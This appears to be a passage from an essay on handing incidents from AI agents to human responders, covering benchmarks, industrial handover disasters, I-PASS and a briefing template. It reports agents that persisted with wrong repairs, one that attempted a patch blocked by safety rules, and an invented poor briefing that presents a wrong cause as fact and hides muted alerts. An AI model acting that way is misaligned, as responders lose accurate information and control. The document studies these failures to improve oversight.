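*The Future of Disaster Response*, by Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, casts doubt on that assumption. Three volunteers each played the incident commander in a simulated city fire, with four, six or ten fire engines controlled by agents. With four engines, the strategies that involved the volunteer generally saved more buildings than the agents did alone. With ten, for two of the three volunteers, the agents alone did better than every strategy that involved the volunteer. Schurr and colleagues had expected that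 one person could direct only a limited number of engines and would start late. Three volunteers are too few to show where the limit lies, but an overloaded commander can evidently make things worse. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, likewise write of today's agents that escalation is "ineffective if the person lacks sufficient context, time, or expertise".

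### When recent errors should count against the agent

An agent's chance of being right also changes during an incident, so it has to decide repeatedly whether to hand over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes this as an optimal-stopping problem. At each step, the agent either defers or continues and observes, based on a running estimate of whether it will eventually get the answer right. The agent in the paper defers to a stronger model instead of a person, which is sensible to try before calling a responder.

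*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's recent record as a factor in deciding when to hand over. The paper argues that an agent's errors tend to cluster because it builds on its own mistakes. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although its earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a file lacked a login step that it had already seen there.

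The model represents this with a Hawkes process, which is also used for clustered events in finance. The rate of errors at any moment is a background rate plus a contribution from each past error, and each contribution fades with time. The model tracks mistaken beliefs and mistaken actions separately, and each kind can raise the rate of the other.

Yan and colleagues checked whether earlier errors help predict later ones in two sets of logs, one from coding agents with 52 errors in 78 test sessions, and another with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. In both, a model that included earlier errors predicted later ones better than a matched model that didn't. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't establish that one error caused the next, since a hard task could by itself produce several in a row.

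The rest of the work is a simulation in which a supervisor can either run a project with AI assistance or leave it to the AI. Running the project costs more but lets the supervisor check the AI's work, which is assumed to make errors less likely to spread. Each switch between the two also adds a cost. A learned policy that tracked recent errors did better than leaving the supervisor or the AI permanently in control.

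How long the person should hold control depended heavily on how strongly errors triggered further errors. In runs that began with the AI in control, the person held control 0.9% of the time when this effect was at half its standard strength, 46.4% at the standard strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times the standard. As the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard, the person's share fell from 76.0% to 13.7%. With a higher switching cost, whichever party started in control kept it for longer.

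These percentages describe an invented project and shouldn't guide a real rota. A wrong action does harm beyond its immediate damage, because it makes the next wrong action more likely. A person may therefore be right to take over after a cluster of small errors, and to keep control for a while after the system looks healthy. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees each error promptly, but an engineer who is asleep won't. Their model sets only how likely a switch is at any moment, so they leave emergency stops to a separate override.

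### Agents that kept repairing and fixed almost nothing

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Hochstein's worry that a stuck agent would keep trying repairs. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) Most benchmarks give an agent one fault and a description of it. SRE-Marathon puts the agent in charge of a running practice system, such as an online shop made up of 20 services, and introduces about sixty faults over an hour, followed by half an hour with no new ones.

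Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. Every two minutes it receives the full history of alerts and has up to 110 seconds to investigate and act. It can restart services, roll back releases, change settings and rewrite code. On average, about six faults are active at a time, and each lasts four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it. For each fault, the agent earns a third of the credit for grouping the alerts correctly, a third for naming the faulty service and the exact cause, and a third for repairing the fault in time.

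Tian and colleagues ran ten methods on three practice systems. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A script that matched each type of alert to a fixed action, without using a language model, came second with 33.5.

With the model Kimi K2.5, all but two of the methods kept acting through most of the period in which faults arrived. More than half of their actions targeted a service that really was faulty, but the remedies were wrong. One agent, ReAct, took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that it never repaired. Four methods on Kimi K2.5 left customers with 24% to 51% more failed or slow requests than if no agent had acted, though the same four reduced the damage when they ran on another model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

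Tian and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, correctly identified a service that was trying to run a non-existent version of its software. The fix was to roll back, but Claude Code first made two unsuccessful changes to the service's settings and then tried a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It rolled back on its next attempt, two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late for the repair to take effect. Another agent facing the same type of fault rolled back within about three minutes and fixed it.

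The conditions were deliberately harsh, with far more faults than a normal hour would bring. Tian and colleagues chose the two models partly for their price, and neither is the most capable available. They cite a 78.5% success rate for leading agents on a benchmark that presents one incident at a time. Their own ReAct agent repaired half the faults in short runs with five faults, 18.3% in short runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full marathon. The short runs also differed from the marathon in other ways, such as keeping faults open until the end, so load may not explain the whole drop.

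None of the 19 tools in SRE-Marathon lets an agent call a person, so the agents couldn't have escalated even if they had recognised that they were stuck. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when agents can't hand over, but not whether these agents would have done so given the option.

### Triggers for calling a person

The failures in SRE-Marathon suggest some triggers for handing over that don't rely on an agent's confidence in itself, but nobody has yet tested them by adding a pager to the benchmark.

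The clearest is a limit on failed repairs. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its diagnosis, and a repair based on a correct diagnosis works nine times in ten. Its first repair has an 81% chance of working, which is above the ten-minute threshold of 0.75. If that repair fails, and repairs based on a wrong diagnosis never work, the chance that the diagnosis was right drops to 47%, and the next repair has only a 43% chance of working. By the threshold rule, the agent should call a person after one failure, though teams might reasonably allow two attempts when repairs take little effort and are easy to undo. Even that more lenient limit would have brought in a person before Claude Code tried its patch.

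A limit on failed attempts won't catch an agent that never tries. An agent named ORBIT grouped the alerts for 77% of the faults and took no action on any of them. As the load grew, its reports rose from about 13 to 152 per turn, which would look like diligence to anyone glancing at the channel. A time limit would catch this. For example, the agent could page someone if customers are still seeing errors ten minutes after the first alert, whether or not it has a theory about the cause.

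The agent should also page if errors rise after one of its own actions, and undo that action if it safely can. Some of these pages will be false alarms, because the agent can't know whether errors would have risen anyway. It should also page when a safety rule blocks an action, because it has just proposed something the team had decided it shouldn't do. A growing number of open faults is a reason to call for help early, while the agent is still repairing some of them and the person has time to catch up.

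After calling a person, an agent can keep reading logs and taking steps that delay further damage until that person takes command. It may also need to finish an action that would be dangerous to abandon halfway. But it should stop attempting the kind of repair that has just failed.

A separate program should keep the counts and page the human responder. ReAct starts a new conversation every two minutes and carries over only the alerts and the incidents it has opened, so it could try the same failed repair a third time as if it were the first. An agent that is overconfident about its repairs may be just as overconfident about whether the last one worked.

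## What shift handoffs in hospitals, plants and control rooms show

When an AI agent calls a responder, the responder at first knows only what the agent passes on and what the live data shows. Operators in plants and control rooms start each shift in much the same position. A shift handoff is usually calmer than a transfer of command at a fire, and the harm from a bad one may take hours to appear. Investigators have reconstructed several shift handoffs in detail because a disaster followed.

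### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, had little physical evidence because most of the platform had sunk, and none of its senior managers had survived. His account of the first explosion is therefore only the most likely one. Macleod and Richardson summarise it in *Piper Alpha* (2018), as does the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, in its *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005).

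The platform separated a flammable liquid, mostly propane, from the natural gas it produced. Two pumps, A and B, could push this liquid into the oil pipeline to shore, and normally one ran while the other stood by. On 6 July, pump A was out of service for work on its motor coupling, but that work hadn't started. A maintenance crew had also removed pump A's relief valve, a safety device that opens if the pressure gets too high. They had almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate, but they hadn't tested the plate for leaks. The valve's normal position was one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away, so someone at the pump couldn't easily see that it was missing.

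Each maintenance job on the platform needed a permit to work, a form that authorises the job and shows operators which equipment they can't use. The coupling and the relief valve had separate permits, with no cross-reference between them.

The crew working on the relief valve hadn't finished by the end of the day shift, and they suspended the permit until the next day rather than work overtime. According to CCPS, their supervisor returned the permit to the control room without telling the operators how far the job had got.

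At the shift change, the outgoing operators told the night shift about the work on the pump but not about the relief valve, and nobody had written about the valve in the control room log or the maintenance log. Occidental, which ran the platform, required maintenance staff and operators to inspect each job together before signing off the permit. But the maintenance crews finished just when the operators were busy with their own handover, so the crews had got into the habit of signing permits and leaving them on a desk. The lead operators didn't go through suspended permits with their successors either.

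At about 21:45, pump B stopped and the night shift couldn't restart it. They knew pump A was out of service for a job nobody had begun, so it was reasonable to try bringing it back. They probably reconnected its power and opened its valves, and liquid then escaped around the loose plate on the floor above. A leak of as little as 30 kilograms over half a minute could have caused the explosion at about 22:00.

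The night shift might not have found the missing permit even if they had looked for it. CCPS thinks one of the two permits was probably in the control room and the other in the safety office. Macleod and Richardson place the suspended permits in the safety office, where staff filed them by trade, not location. An operator looking for all the suspended permits for pump A would have had to guess which trades had been working on it.

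A better handover would probably have prevented the first explosion, but the poor handover doesn't explain why so many people died. Staff had switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers, and nobody could get through the smoke to start them. Neighbouring platforms kept sending oil down the shared pipeline for 40 minutes or more, which fed the fire. Many of the crew went to the living quarters to await evacuation, as they had been trained to do, and 81 people died there from the smoke.

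Ten months earlier, an accident that killed a rigger on the platform had exposed weaknesses in both the permit system and the shift handover, but Occidental did not substantially improve the permit system. One staff member said of the handovers and logs that it was "a surprise when you found out some things which were going on".

### Texas City and Buncefield

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180 while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) examines the shift change before the explosion in detail.

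During the night, an operator had begun filling a 52-metre tower, along with its pipes and heat exchangers, with flammable liquid, then stopped so that the day shift could carry on. He didn't use the startup checklist, on which operators were supposed to initial each step, so he left no record of what he had completed. He briefly described his work to his supervisor and to a colleague in the central control room, then went home about an hour before his shift ended. The logbook entry about the unit was a single line of jargon. CSB quotes it in two different wordings, and neither shows how full the equipment was.

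The colleague briefed the day operator shortly after 6:00, but he hadn't filled the tower himself and could tell him little beyond what was in the logbook. The day operator took the entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid. An experienced supervisor arrived more than an hour late and didn't speak to anyone from the night shift.

The day operator then pumped in more liquid for about three hours while little or none flowed out. By 13:04 the liquid stood 48 metres high, but the gauge, which covered only the bottom of the tower, showed 2.4 metres and falling. A backup alarm should have sounded during the night, but nobody noticed that it hadn't, so the fault wasn't logged. Its continued silence helped convince the day operator that the level was going down.

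It's hard to say whether a better handover would have prevented the explosion. The day operator could see from the gauge that the tower was already fuller than the procedure allowed, but he thought this was normal because operators routinely overfilled it. He also kept the outlet closed because he had misunderstood an instruction about where to send the product. He was working his 29th 12-hour shift in 29 days. Still, the CSB counts the night shift's unclear account of how much liquid the unit held as one of two critical miscommunications that delayed draining the tower.

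The Buncefield oil depot, north-west of London, exploded in December 2005 after a petrol tank overflowed. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died. Three pipelines supplied the site, and its supervisors controlled only one of them, the Finaline. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's regulators of major industrial hazards, the supervisors' handover form had space only for the Finaline. They passed on information about the other two pipelines from memory or in occasional notes, if at all. On the night of the explosion, they seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

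In *The contribution of fatigue and shift-work to the Buncefield explosion*, Wilkinson and Bell (2015), who both worked on the official investigation, trace this mistake back through several handovers. As the supervisors understood the arrangement, neither of the tanks being filled would fill up that night, so they didn't expect an alarm. At 03:05 the gauge on Tank 912 stuck. The tank's alarms depended on the same gauge, so they stayed silent, which seemed normal to the supervisors. An independent switch should have shut off the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its lever in position. Petrol was spilling from the roof by 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:00.

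At Buncefield, the same two supervisors had been involved in the handovers since 9 December. Wilkinson and Lardner (2013) describe the danger of this in *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield*. With 12-hour shifts, a person often hands over to a colleague and takes over from the same colleague half a day later. Both know the plant well, and there are fewer handovers where information can be lost. But if one passes on a mistake, it can come back 12 hours later unquestioned. An engineer and an AI agent that hand an incident back and forth overnight could easily repeat each other's mistakes in the same way.

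The supervisors also failed to pass on that the gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Sometimes a supervisor freed it and sometimes a contractor came out, but nobody recorded these failures in the defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how frequent they were. The handover form made this worse. It had space for the state of things at the end of a shift but not for what had happened during it, so a supervisor who had freed the gauge at midnight could truthfully report at 07:00 that it was working.

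### Why the next shift didn't know

In all three cases, the true state of the plant was in no record that the next shift read.

| | What the incoming staff believed | What was true | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | Pump A was intact and could go back into use | Its relief valve was missing | On a suspended permit, filed elsewhere |
| Texas City | Only the tower contained liquid | The pipes and heat exchangers were full too | In the memory of an operator who had gone home |
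| Buncefield | No tank would become full that night | Tank 912 was about to overflow | Partly with the operators of the other pipelines, and on no handover form |

The incoming staff also had no way to tell that information was missing, because a log with no entry about a relief valve looks the same whether the valve is in place or on a workbench. The night shift on Piper Alpha could have asked about the valve only if they already suspected that someone had removed it.

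In its leaflet for plant workers, *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), CCPS recommends logging the status of all equipment and taking time to make sure the incoming staff understand it. This is reasonable after Piper Alpha, but a log of everything soon gets too long to read at a shift change. Wilkinson and Lardner recommend leaving out unnecessary information, since people stop taking a log seriously if most of it doesn't matter. They also want each site to work out in advance which facts are needed to prevent a major accident, which nobody had done at Buncefield.

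An AI agent that logs each command as it runs it would avoid the omission at Texas City, but not the one on Piper Alpha, where the missing entry concerned another crew's work. During an outage, the equivalent omission might be that a database team has switched off a backup for maintenance. The agent also needs to collect other teams' unfinished work on the systems involved and list it by system in the handoff.

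Texas City and Buncefield also show a limit of the advice to check an outgoing commander's account against live data. The day operator at Texas City checked live data, but the gauge was wrong. He would have done better to compare how much liquid was entering the tower with how much was leaving. CSB notes that the procedure didn't tell him to do this and that the two flows appeared on different screens. At Buncefield, the supervisors couldn't see the flow rates in two of the three pipelines. In a computing outage, if the agent reports that a queue of orders is nearly empty, the responder can make the same kind of check by comparing the number of orders going in with the number coming out.

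Some handovers are riskier than others, and people can often tell which in advance. Wilkinson and Lardner list a handover as riskier when it follows a long absence, pairs an experienced person with an inexperienced one, takes place while the plant is behaving abnormally, falls in the middle of a maintenance job or happens while a safety system is off. The last Piper Alpha handover took place while two maintenance jobs were unfinished. One of the handovers before Buncefield involved a supervisor who had worked independently on shift for only six weeks. Most handoffs from an agent to an engineer will also meet at least one of these conditions, because the system is failing and the engineer has often been away from it for hours.

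Wilkinson and Lardner conclude that companies already have good guidance on handovers and mainly need to apply it. The accidents are strong evidence that bad handovers can contribute to disasters, but they can't show how much the guidance helps. Investigators study the handovers that came before an explosion, not the hundreds of equally careless ones after which nothing happened. Measuring an improvement requires counting errors across many ordinary handoffs.

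### I-PASS in hospitals

Hospitals are a better place to do this, because they hand over many patients and keep records on each. Their failures also look familiar. In 1995, surgeons in Tampa amputated the wrong leg of a patient, Willie King. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) mention in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* that one contributing factor was a handoff between two nurses that left out the fact that a clerk had entered the wrong leg for amputation.

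Patterson and colleagues also discuss wards where the outgoing nurses record their reports on tape and the whole incoming shift listens. This has a real advantage, since every nurse then knows, for example, which patients have asked not to be resuscitated. But nobody can question a tape. Nurses who have to share one recorder may also record well before the shift ends, and by the time anybody listens, the patients may have changed. Patterson and colleagues suggest keeping the shared report and adding a short face-to-face meeting at the end, when the outgoing nurse hands over a pager or some other object that stands for responsibility for the patients. (A briefing that an AI agent writes into a ticket has the tape's weakness if nobody can reach the agent afterwards.)

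The best-known structured handoff in hospitals is I-PASS, named for the initials of its five elements. The example in the table is invented.

| Element | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, needs watching or is unstable | A six-year-old girl who needs watching |
| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan | Admitted yesterday with pneumonia, now on antibiotics and a little oxygen |
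| Action list | What to do, when, and who will do it | The night doctor checks her breathing at 22:00 and 02:00 |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen, and what to do if it does | If she needs more oxygen, order a chest X-ray and call the senior doctor |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor sums up what they heard, asks questions and repeats the main actions | "So I check her at ten and two, and call if her oxygen goes up" |

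Severity comes first so that the incoming doctor knows which patients need the closest attention. The action list separates what the doctor has to do from what they only need to know, because it's easy to lose a task in a long history. The synthesis includes a read-back, in which the receiver repeats what was said so that the sender can correct it. The receiver has to do a little more than repeat, though, because someone can repeat a sentence accurately without understanding it.

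Contingency planning may be the element that the Piper Alpha operators needed most. The outgoing shift possibly didn't know about the relief valve, in which case describing what they knew more carefully wouldn't have helped. But if someone had asked "what will you do if pump B stops?", the obvious answer would have been to start pump A. Somebody might then have checked whether pump A was fit to start and looked for every open permit on it. This is speculative, but a question about the future can reveal a gap that a summary of the past would miss.

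For *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues trained resident doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals to use I-PASS. They compared errors before and after the training, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 (30%). Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after, so longer conversations don't explain the improvement.

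These are large effects, but the study had no control group. The hospitals might have become safer over the same period for other reasons, and doctors who know that their errors are being studied may be more careful. Harm that the researchers judged unpreventable didn't change significantly, which is weak evidence against the idea that the patients were just less ill in the second period. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction in errors. They may have had too few patients to show a clear improvement, or I-PASS may have helped them less.

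Besides introducing the five headings, the hospitals trained the residents, had senior doctors observe handoffs and give feedback, changed the written handoff document and ran a campaign to keep the new habits going. The study is evidence for the whole programme and can't show how much any one element contributed. A company that pastes the I-PASS headings into its agent's instructions would be adopting the easiest part, and shouldn't expect 30% less harm from it.

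Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) later followed the programme at 32 hospitals, including adult wards, in *Implementation of the I-PASS Handoff Program in Diverse Clinical Environments*. Reports of harm related to handoffs fell by 47%, so the first result is less likely to be limited to a few children's wards. However, the reports came from residents who knew about the programme and may have become less inclined to blame a handoff. The 2014 study found smaller reductions but searched for errors more thoroughly, so its figures are probably the better guide to what I-PASS can do.

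### Ordinary handoffs in four control rooms

Patterson and colleagues studied how experienced staff carry out routine handoffs. They revisited observers' notes from four settings where a mistake can have severe consequences.

| Setting | Hours of observation | Typical length of the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle mission control, Texas | 67 | 10 minutes |
| Two nuclear power plants, Canada | 177 | 10 to 15 minutes |
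| A railway dispatch centre, United States | 60 | 5 to 10 minutes |
| An ambulance dispatch centre, Toronto | 118 | 1 to 5 minutes |

Earlier research in mission control had identified seven costs of failing to be told something at a handoff, or of forgetting or misunderstanding it. The incoming person may:

- have a wrong or incomplete picture of the system;
- not know about important data or events;
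- be unprepared for the effects of earlier events;
- fail to anticipate what happens next;
- lack knowledge that the job requires;
- drop work in progress, or do it again;
- change goals, decisions, priorities or plans for no good reason.

A single omission can lead to several of these problems. The night shift on Piper Alpha had incomplete information about pump A, so they couldn't anticipate what would happen when they started it.

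A handoff can also help, because the incoming person sees the problem fresh. In 16 handoffs at mission control, incoming staff asked 75 questions. Only eight were attempts to catch a mistake, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Most of the others asked for detail, checked understanding or brought up a new subject. Still, someone who has spent ten hours on one theory is unlikely to ask themselves if they know it for sure. An incoming engineer can likewise question an agent that has settled on the wrong diagnosis, provided that the briefing allows for questions.

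Patterson and colleagues listed 21 handoff strategies and found 19 of them in at least one of the four settings, though staff used some only when they felt a need. In all four, staff normally briefed each other face to face and put off other work, except monitoring the system, until the briefing was over. The incoming person also checked the state of the system independently. At the nuclear plants, this meant reviewing the displays and alarms on the control panels, which operators call "walking the board".

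Staff also made it obvious who was responsible. A nuclear operator took over by taking a colleague's seat at the desk. Dispatchers did this too, and also took over the audio system. One ambulance dispatcher told the observers it was "almost insulting" to plug in headphones before the outgoing person had finished, because everybody would read it as taking over. A person and an AI agent don't share a chair or headphones, so they would have to use Google's spoken question and answer to show who is responsible.

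If a short critical task was under way, staff finished it before handing over responsibility. In one exceptional case at mission control, the outgoing controller stayed responsible for several extra hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in one of the shuttle's power units.

Mission control did more at handoffs than the other settings. The outgoing controller wrote a one-paragraph summary before the briefing, then stayed for an hour while the incoming one worked. Controllers also kept colleagues on call and updated them regularly. They also passed on their views on decisions that might come up again. For example, one outgoing controller thought that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during re-entry, to avoid relying on a faulty system. The incoming controller could then defend that view if somebody reopened the question. Passing on the reasons matters because an incoming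 person who hears only the plan may continue it without ever deciding to, as O'Loughlin apparently did with the rescue strategy at Grenfell Tower.

### Why nobody read anything back

Patterson and colleagues never observed two of the strategies, read-back and covering the subjects in the same order every time. I-PASS includes them, but a handoff designed by copying the experts in the study would leave out both strategies.

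The observers may have missed some read-backs, because they took their notes by hand for other purposes, such as designing better displays for train dispatchers. Patterson and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked evidence. But the original observers went through their own notes, and a second person who knew each setting checked their conclusions. The observers might well have missed a controller murmuring "off until four, right", but they probably would have noticed a formal read-back at every handoff. So it seems safe to say that none of the four settings routinely used formal read-backs.

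Another possibility is that other safeguards did the same job. In mission control, colleagues listened to briefings over the audio system and could correct a misunderstanding at once, and the outgoing controller had another hour to notice one. Ambulance dispatchers often overheard each other's briefings too. This explanation fits the nuclear plants and the railway centre less well. The observers didn't see anybody there listen in on other people's briefings, and outgoing staff rarely stayed on, so operators had only their questions, logs and displays to help them catch a misunderstanding.

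The displays may explain much of this. An ambulance dispatcher doesn't tell the next one where the ambulances are, because both can see them on a map. The briefing covers what the map gets wrong or leaves out, such as a broken stretcher. Hospitals had no comparable overview of a patient when Patterson and colleagues were writing, so doctors and nurses had to say more. This meant they could mishear more and had more reason to confirm what they heard.

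The control rooms may also have stood to benefit from read-back and simply never adopted it. Patterson and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the 21 strategies worked, so the absence of read-back from four competent workplaces isn't evidence that it's useless. According to Wilkinson and Lardner, the Buncefield supervisors had no arrangement for confirming or repeating key information either. But read-back might not have helped them, because it catches differences between what one person meant and what the other understood. By the last night the two supervisors shared the same wrong picture, and they could have repeated it to each other accurately without noticing the error.

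The dispatchers probably didn't follow a fixed order mainly because they shared displays. Going through every subject in turn would have taken up much of a three-minute briefing with things both people could already see. They did have standard topics, something like a mental checklist, and an incoming dispatcher would raise one if the outgoing dispatcher seemed to have missed it. Air traffic controllers, who hand over roughly every hour and a half, do follow a set sequence. Wilkinson and Lardner describe the controllers' mnemonic, PRAWNS, which runs from barometric pressure and the runway in use to the strips that carry flight data.

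An engineer who joins an outage from home is partly in the dispatcher's position and partly in the doctor's. The engineer can see live displays, so the agent needn't read out every measurement. But usually nobody is listening in who could correct a misunderstanding, and nobody sits beside the engineer for the first hour. A read-back of the main fault, the changes already made and the next action would take perhaps half a minute and seems well worth doing, although no study has isolated its effect.

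A fixed order also makes some omissions visible. If every briefing includes a line for equipment that other teams have taken out of service, an empty line prompts the engineer to ask about it. If the agent finds no such equipment, it should write "none found" and name the records it searched, so that the engineer can tell a completed check from a skipped one. This works only if the template has the right lines. The Buncefield supervisors used a form, but it had no space for the pipeline that was filling Tank 912.

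## What an agent should tell the person who takes over

An AI agent will fill in whatever briefing template its team writes, so the team has to choose the right items to include. Form 201 and I-PASS supply many of them, such as the current situation and what to do next. An agent with write access needs several more items because it can change a system many times before a person joins, and some of those changes may still be running when it hands over.

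| Line in the briefing | Why the responder needs it |
|---|---|
| Current state and impact, with the time | To judge how urgent the incident is and whether it's getting worse |
| Next decision and its deadline | To know what can't wait until they have read the rest |
| Observed facts, each with its source | To check them, and to look for another explanation if the agent's is wrong |
| Inferences, with a stated confidence | To avoid treating a guess as a fact |
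| Causes ruled out, and how | To avoid repeating the work, and to reopen a cause if the test was weak |
| Changes made, and the result of each | To tell the original fault from the effects of the repairs |
| Actions in progress | To avoid repeating an action or working against it |
| What can be undone, and how | To know which changes they can still reverse |
| Alarms silenced and limits overridden | To know when silence doesn't mean that all is well |
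| Limits on the agent's authority | To know what won't happen unless a person does it |

The state and the next decision come first because an engineer who has just woken up may not read much further.

A list of changes is of little use without their results, because a responder who reads only "rolled back the release" still has to find out whether it helped. Anthropic describes an evening when about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced this to a setting that somebody had switched on that morning, and an engineer asked a colleague to switch it off. Three minutes later, Claude reported that the rules skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

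When an agent reports actions in progress, it shouldn't rely on its own memory of what it started. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a separate control program at Google that carries out agents' changes, tracks the long-running ones and checks whether each has worked. An agent could copy the actions in progress from such a program's records into its briefing.

The agent should also say which undo steps it has tested and which it only expects to work. For example, rolling back a release restores the old code but not the customer records that the new code altered. If the agent doesn't know whether a backup will restore the data, it should say so. Otherwise the responder may wrongly assume that the data is lost and not try to recover it, or that it's safe and overwrite the only copy.

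The briefing should list any alarm the agent has muted and when it will come back on, because silenced alarms are easy to forget. Operators at Texas City and Buncefield took an alarm's silence as a sign that all was well, and a responder who isn't told about a muted alarm will do the same. The line on authority should include what the agent will keep doing unless someone stops it, as well as what it isn't allowed to do.

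### Separating facts from inferences

In his 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie explains why facts and inferences need separate lines. He is a reliability engineer at Anthropic who helps keep Claude running and uses it to investigate outages. He considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but doesn't trust it to work out causes.

Palcuie's main example involves a cache. Claude's servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed, so they don't have to process a whole conversation again for each new word. If they lose this cache, they suddenly have to reprocess a lot of prompts. On his graphs, requests then roughly double as errors appear, and both later fall together. Each time he asked Claude what had happened, it answered that demand had risen and the team needed more servers.

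Palcuie corrected this six or seven times. He says a note in Claude's standing instructions fixes this one case, but Claude will still mistake correlation for cause in "the other 99 situations". He also expects a new team member would believe the capacity explanation immediately. Newer versions of Claude may do better.

Claude had read the graph correctly. If its briefing had listed "requests doubled" and "errors began at the same moment" as facts, and "demand has risen" as an inference, a responder could have asked what else would produce the same graph.

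Kiro's agent avoided a similar mistake a week before the Sunday-morning incident. An alarm on another new model seemed to indicate a capacity shortage across the whole model. According to Somarouthu, the agent matched every error to the record of where its request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. A general shortage should have affected the other groups too. The remaining explanation was uneven quotas across the groups, and checking this exposed a bug in a system that Kiro depends on.

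The agent made progress because it ran a query that could distinguish between the two explanations. The line for causes ruled out should name that query and its result. For example, "General shortage ruled out, because two groups of servers produced 96.5% of the errors" gives the responder something to check, while "Capacity ruled out" does not. For difficult judgments, Kiro's agent also asks models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. If the models still disagree when a person takes over, the briefing should include that.

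An agent's stated confidence is useful, but the responder shouldn't take it at face value, because the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested often overrated themselves. The responder shouldn't rely on tone either, since Budichenko warns in *AI Agents for Incident Response* that models' explanations sounded confident whether or not they were correct.

In one case from Palcuie's talk, Claude was equally definite and apparently right. On New Year's Eve, it traced a rise in server errors to requests containing exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them, out of roughly 4,000 that had the same type of email address and appeared in the same period. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug and wouldn't have called in the account abuse team.

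A percentage helps most when the agent also says what would change it, for example "70%, but much lower if the cache turns out to be full".

Vague wording is worse than an imperfect number. For *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026), two experienced nurses read 203 synthetic handovers and marked every phrase they considered uncertain, such as "I think ENT reviewed him" or "Bloods to be checked later". The nurses barely agreed, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The best language model scored 0.41 out of 1 at finding the phrases both nurses had marked, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

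Open admissions of ignorance, such as "I don't know his allergies", were easier to recognise. The nurses' agreement rose to 0.40, and the best models scored 0.84. There were few examples, so the true score could be as low as 0.63. An agent should therefore write "not known: whether any customer has paid twice" rather than "payments should mostly be fine".

### A briefing for a payment outage

Suppose again that an agent is handling a payment outage. It has rolled back one release and is restarting servers in groups when the engineer joins. The details below are invented. A poor briefing might read:

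> Checkout is having issues because a traffic surge is overwhelming the payment service. I've investigated thoroughly and taken several steps, including rolling back a recent release and restarting servers. Error rates are improving, and the database looks healthy. I also tuned some alerts to reduce noise. Adding more servers should fully resolve this. Let me know how you'd like to proceed!

In the better version, each word in italics would be a link.

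| Line | Entry at 02:46 |
|---|---|
| State and impact | 22% of card payments are failing, down from 38% at 02:30. Failures began at 02:20 (*graph*). |
| Next decision | Postpone the 03:00 subscription renewals (60,000 cards)? Decide by 02:58. |
| Facts | Release 418 went out at 02:14 (*log*). Our requests to the card network doubled at 02:20 (*query*). The network is refusing requests above our limit (*errors*). |
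| Inference | Release 418 emptied our store of card details, so our servers now ask the card network every time. 70% sure. I haven't checked whether the store is refilling. |
| Ruled out | A surge in customers: the number at checkout matches last Sunday's (*query*). A slow database: response times are normal (*query*). |
| Not known | Whether any customer has paid twice. |
| Changes and results | 02:31, rolled back to release 417: failures fell to 25% by 02:38. 02:38, began restarting servers to clear stuck requests: little effect so far. |
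| In progress | Restarting 12 servers, three at a time. Six are done, and the last three should finish at 02:54. |
| Can be undone | I can reinstall release 418 in four minutes. I can stop the restarts between groups. |
| Silenced | The "too few servers" alarm, until 03:15. |
| Authority | I'll finish the restarts unless you stop me. I can't postpone renewals or issue refunds. Are you now the incident commander? |

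The better version is much longer, but the engineer can act after reading two lines. The poor version's most damaging mistake is leaving out the renewals. They start in 14 minutes, many would probably fail, and the agent isn't allowed to postpone them.

It also presents a wrong cause as a fact. The number of customers hasn't changed, so there is no surge. An engineer who followed the advice to add servers would send more requests to a card network that is already refusing them.

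The other problems come from vague wording. The agent says error rates are "improving", but more than a fifth of payments still fail. "Restarting servers" could mean the restart is finished or still under way, so the engineer might restart them again. "Tuned some alerts" leaves out that nobody will get a page until 03:15, even if servers really do fail. In the closing sentence, the agent is polite but doesn't ask for a particular decision or settle who is in command.

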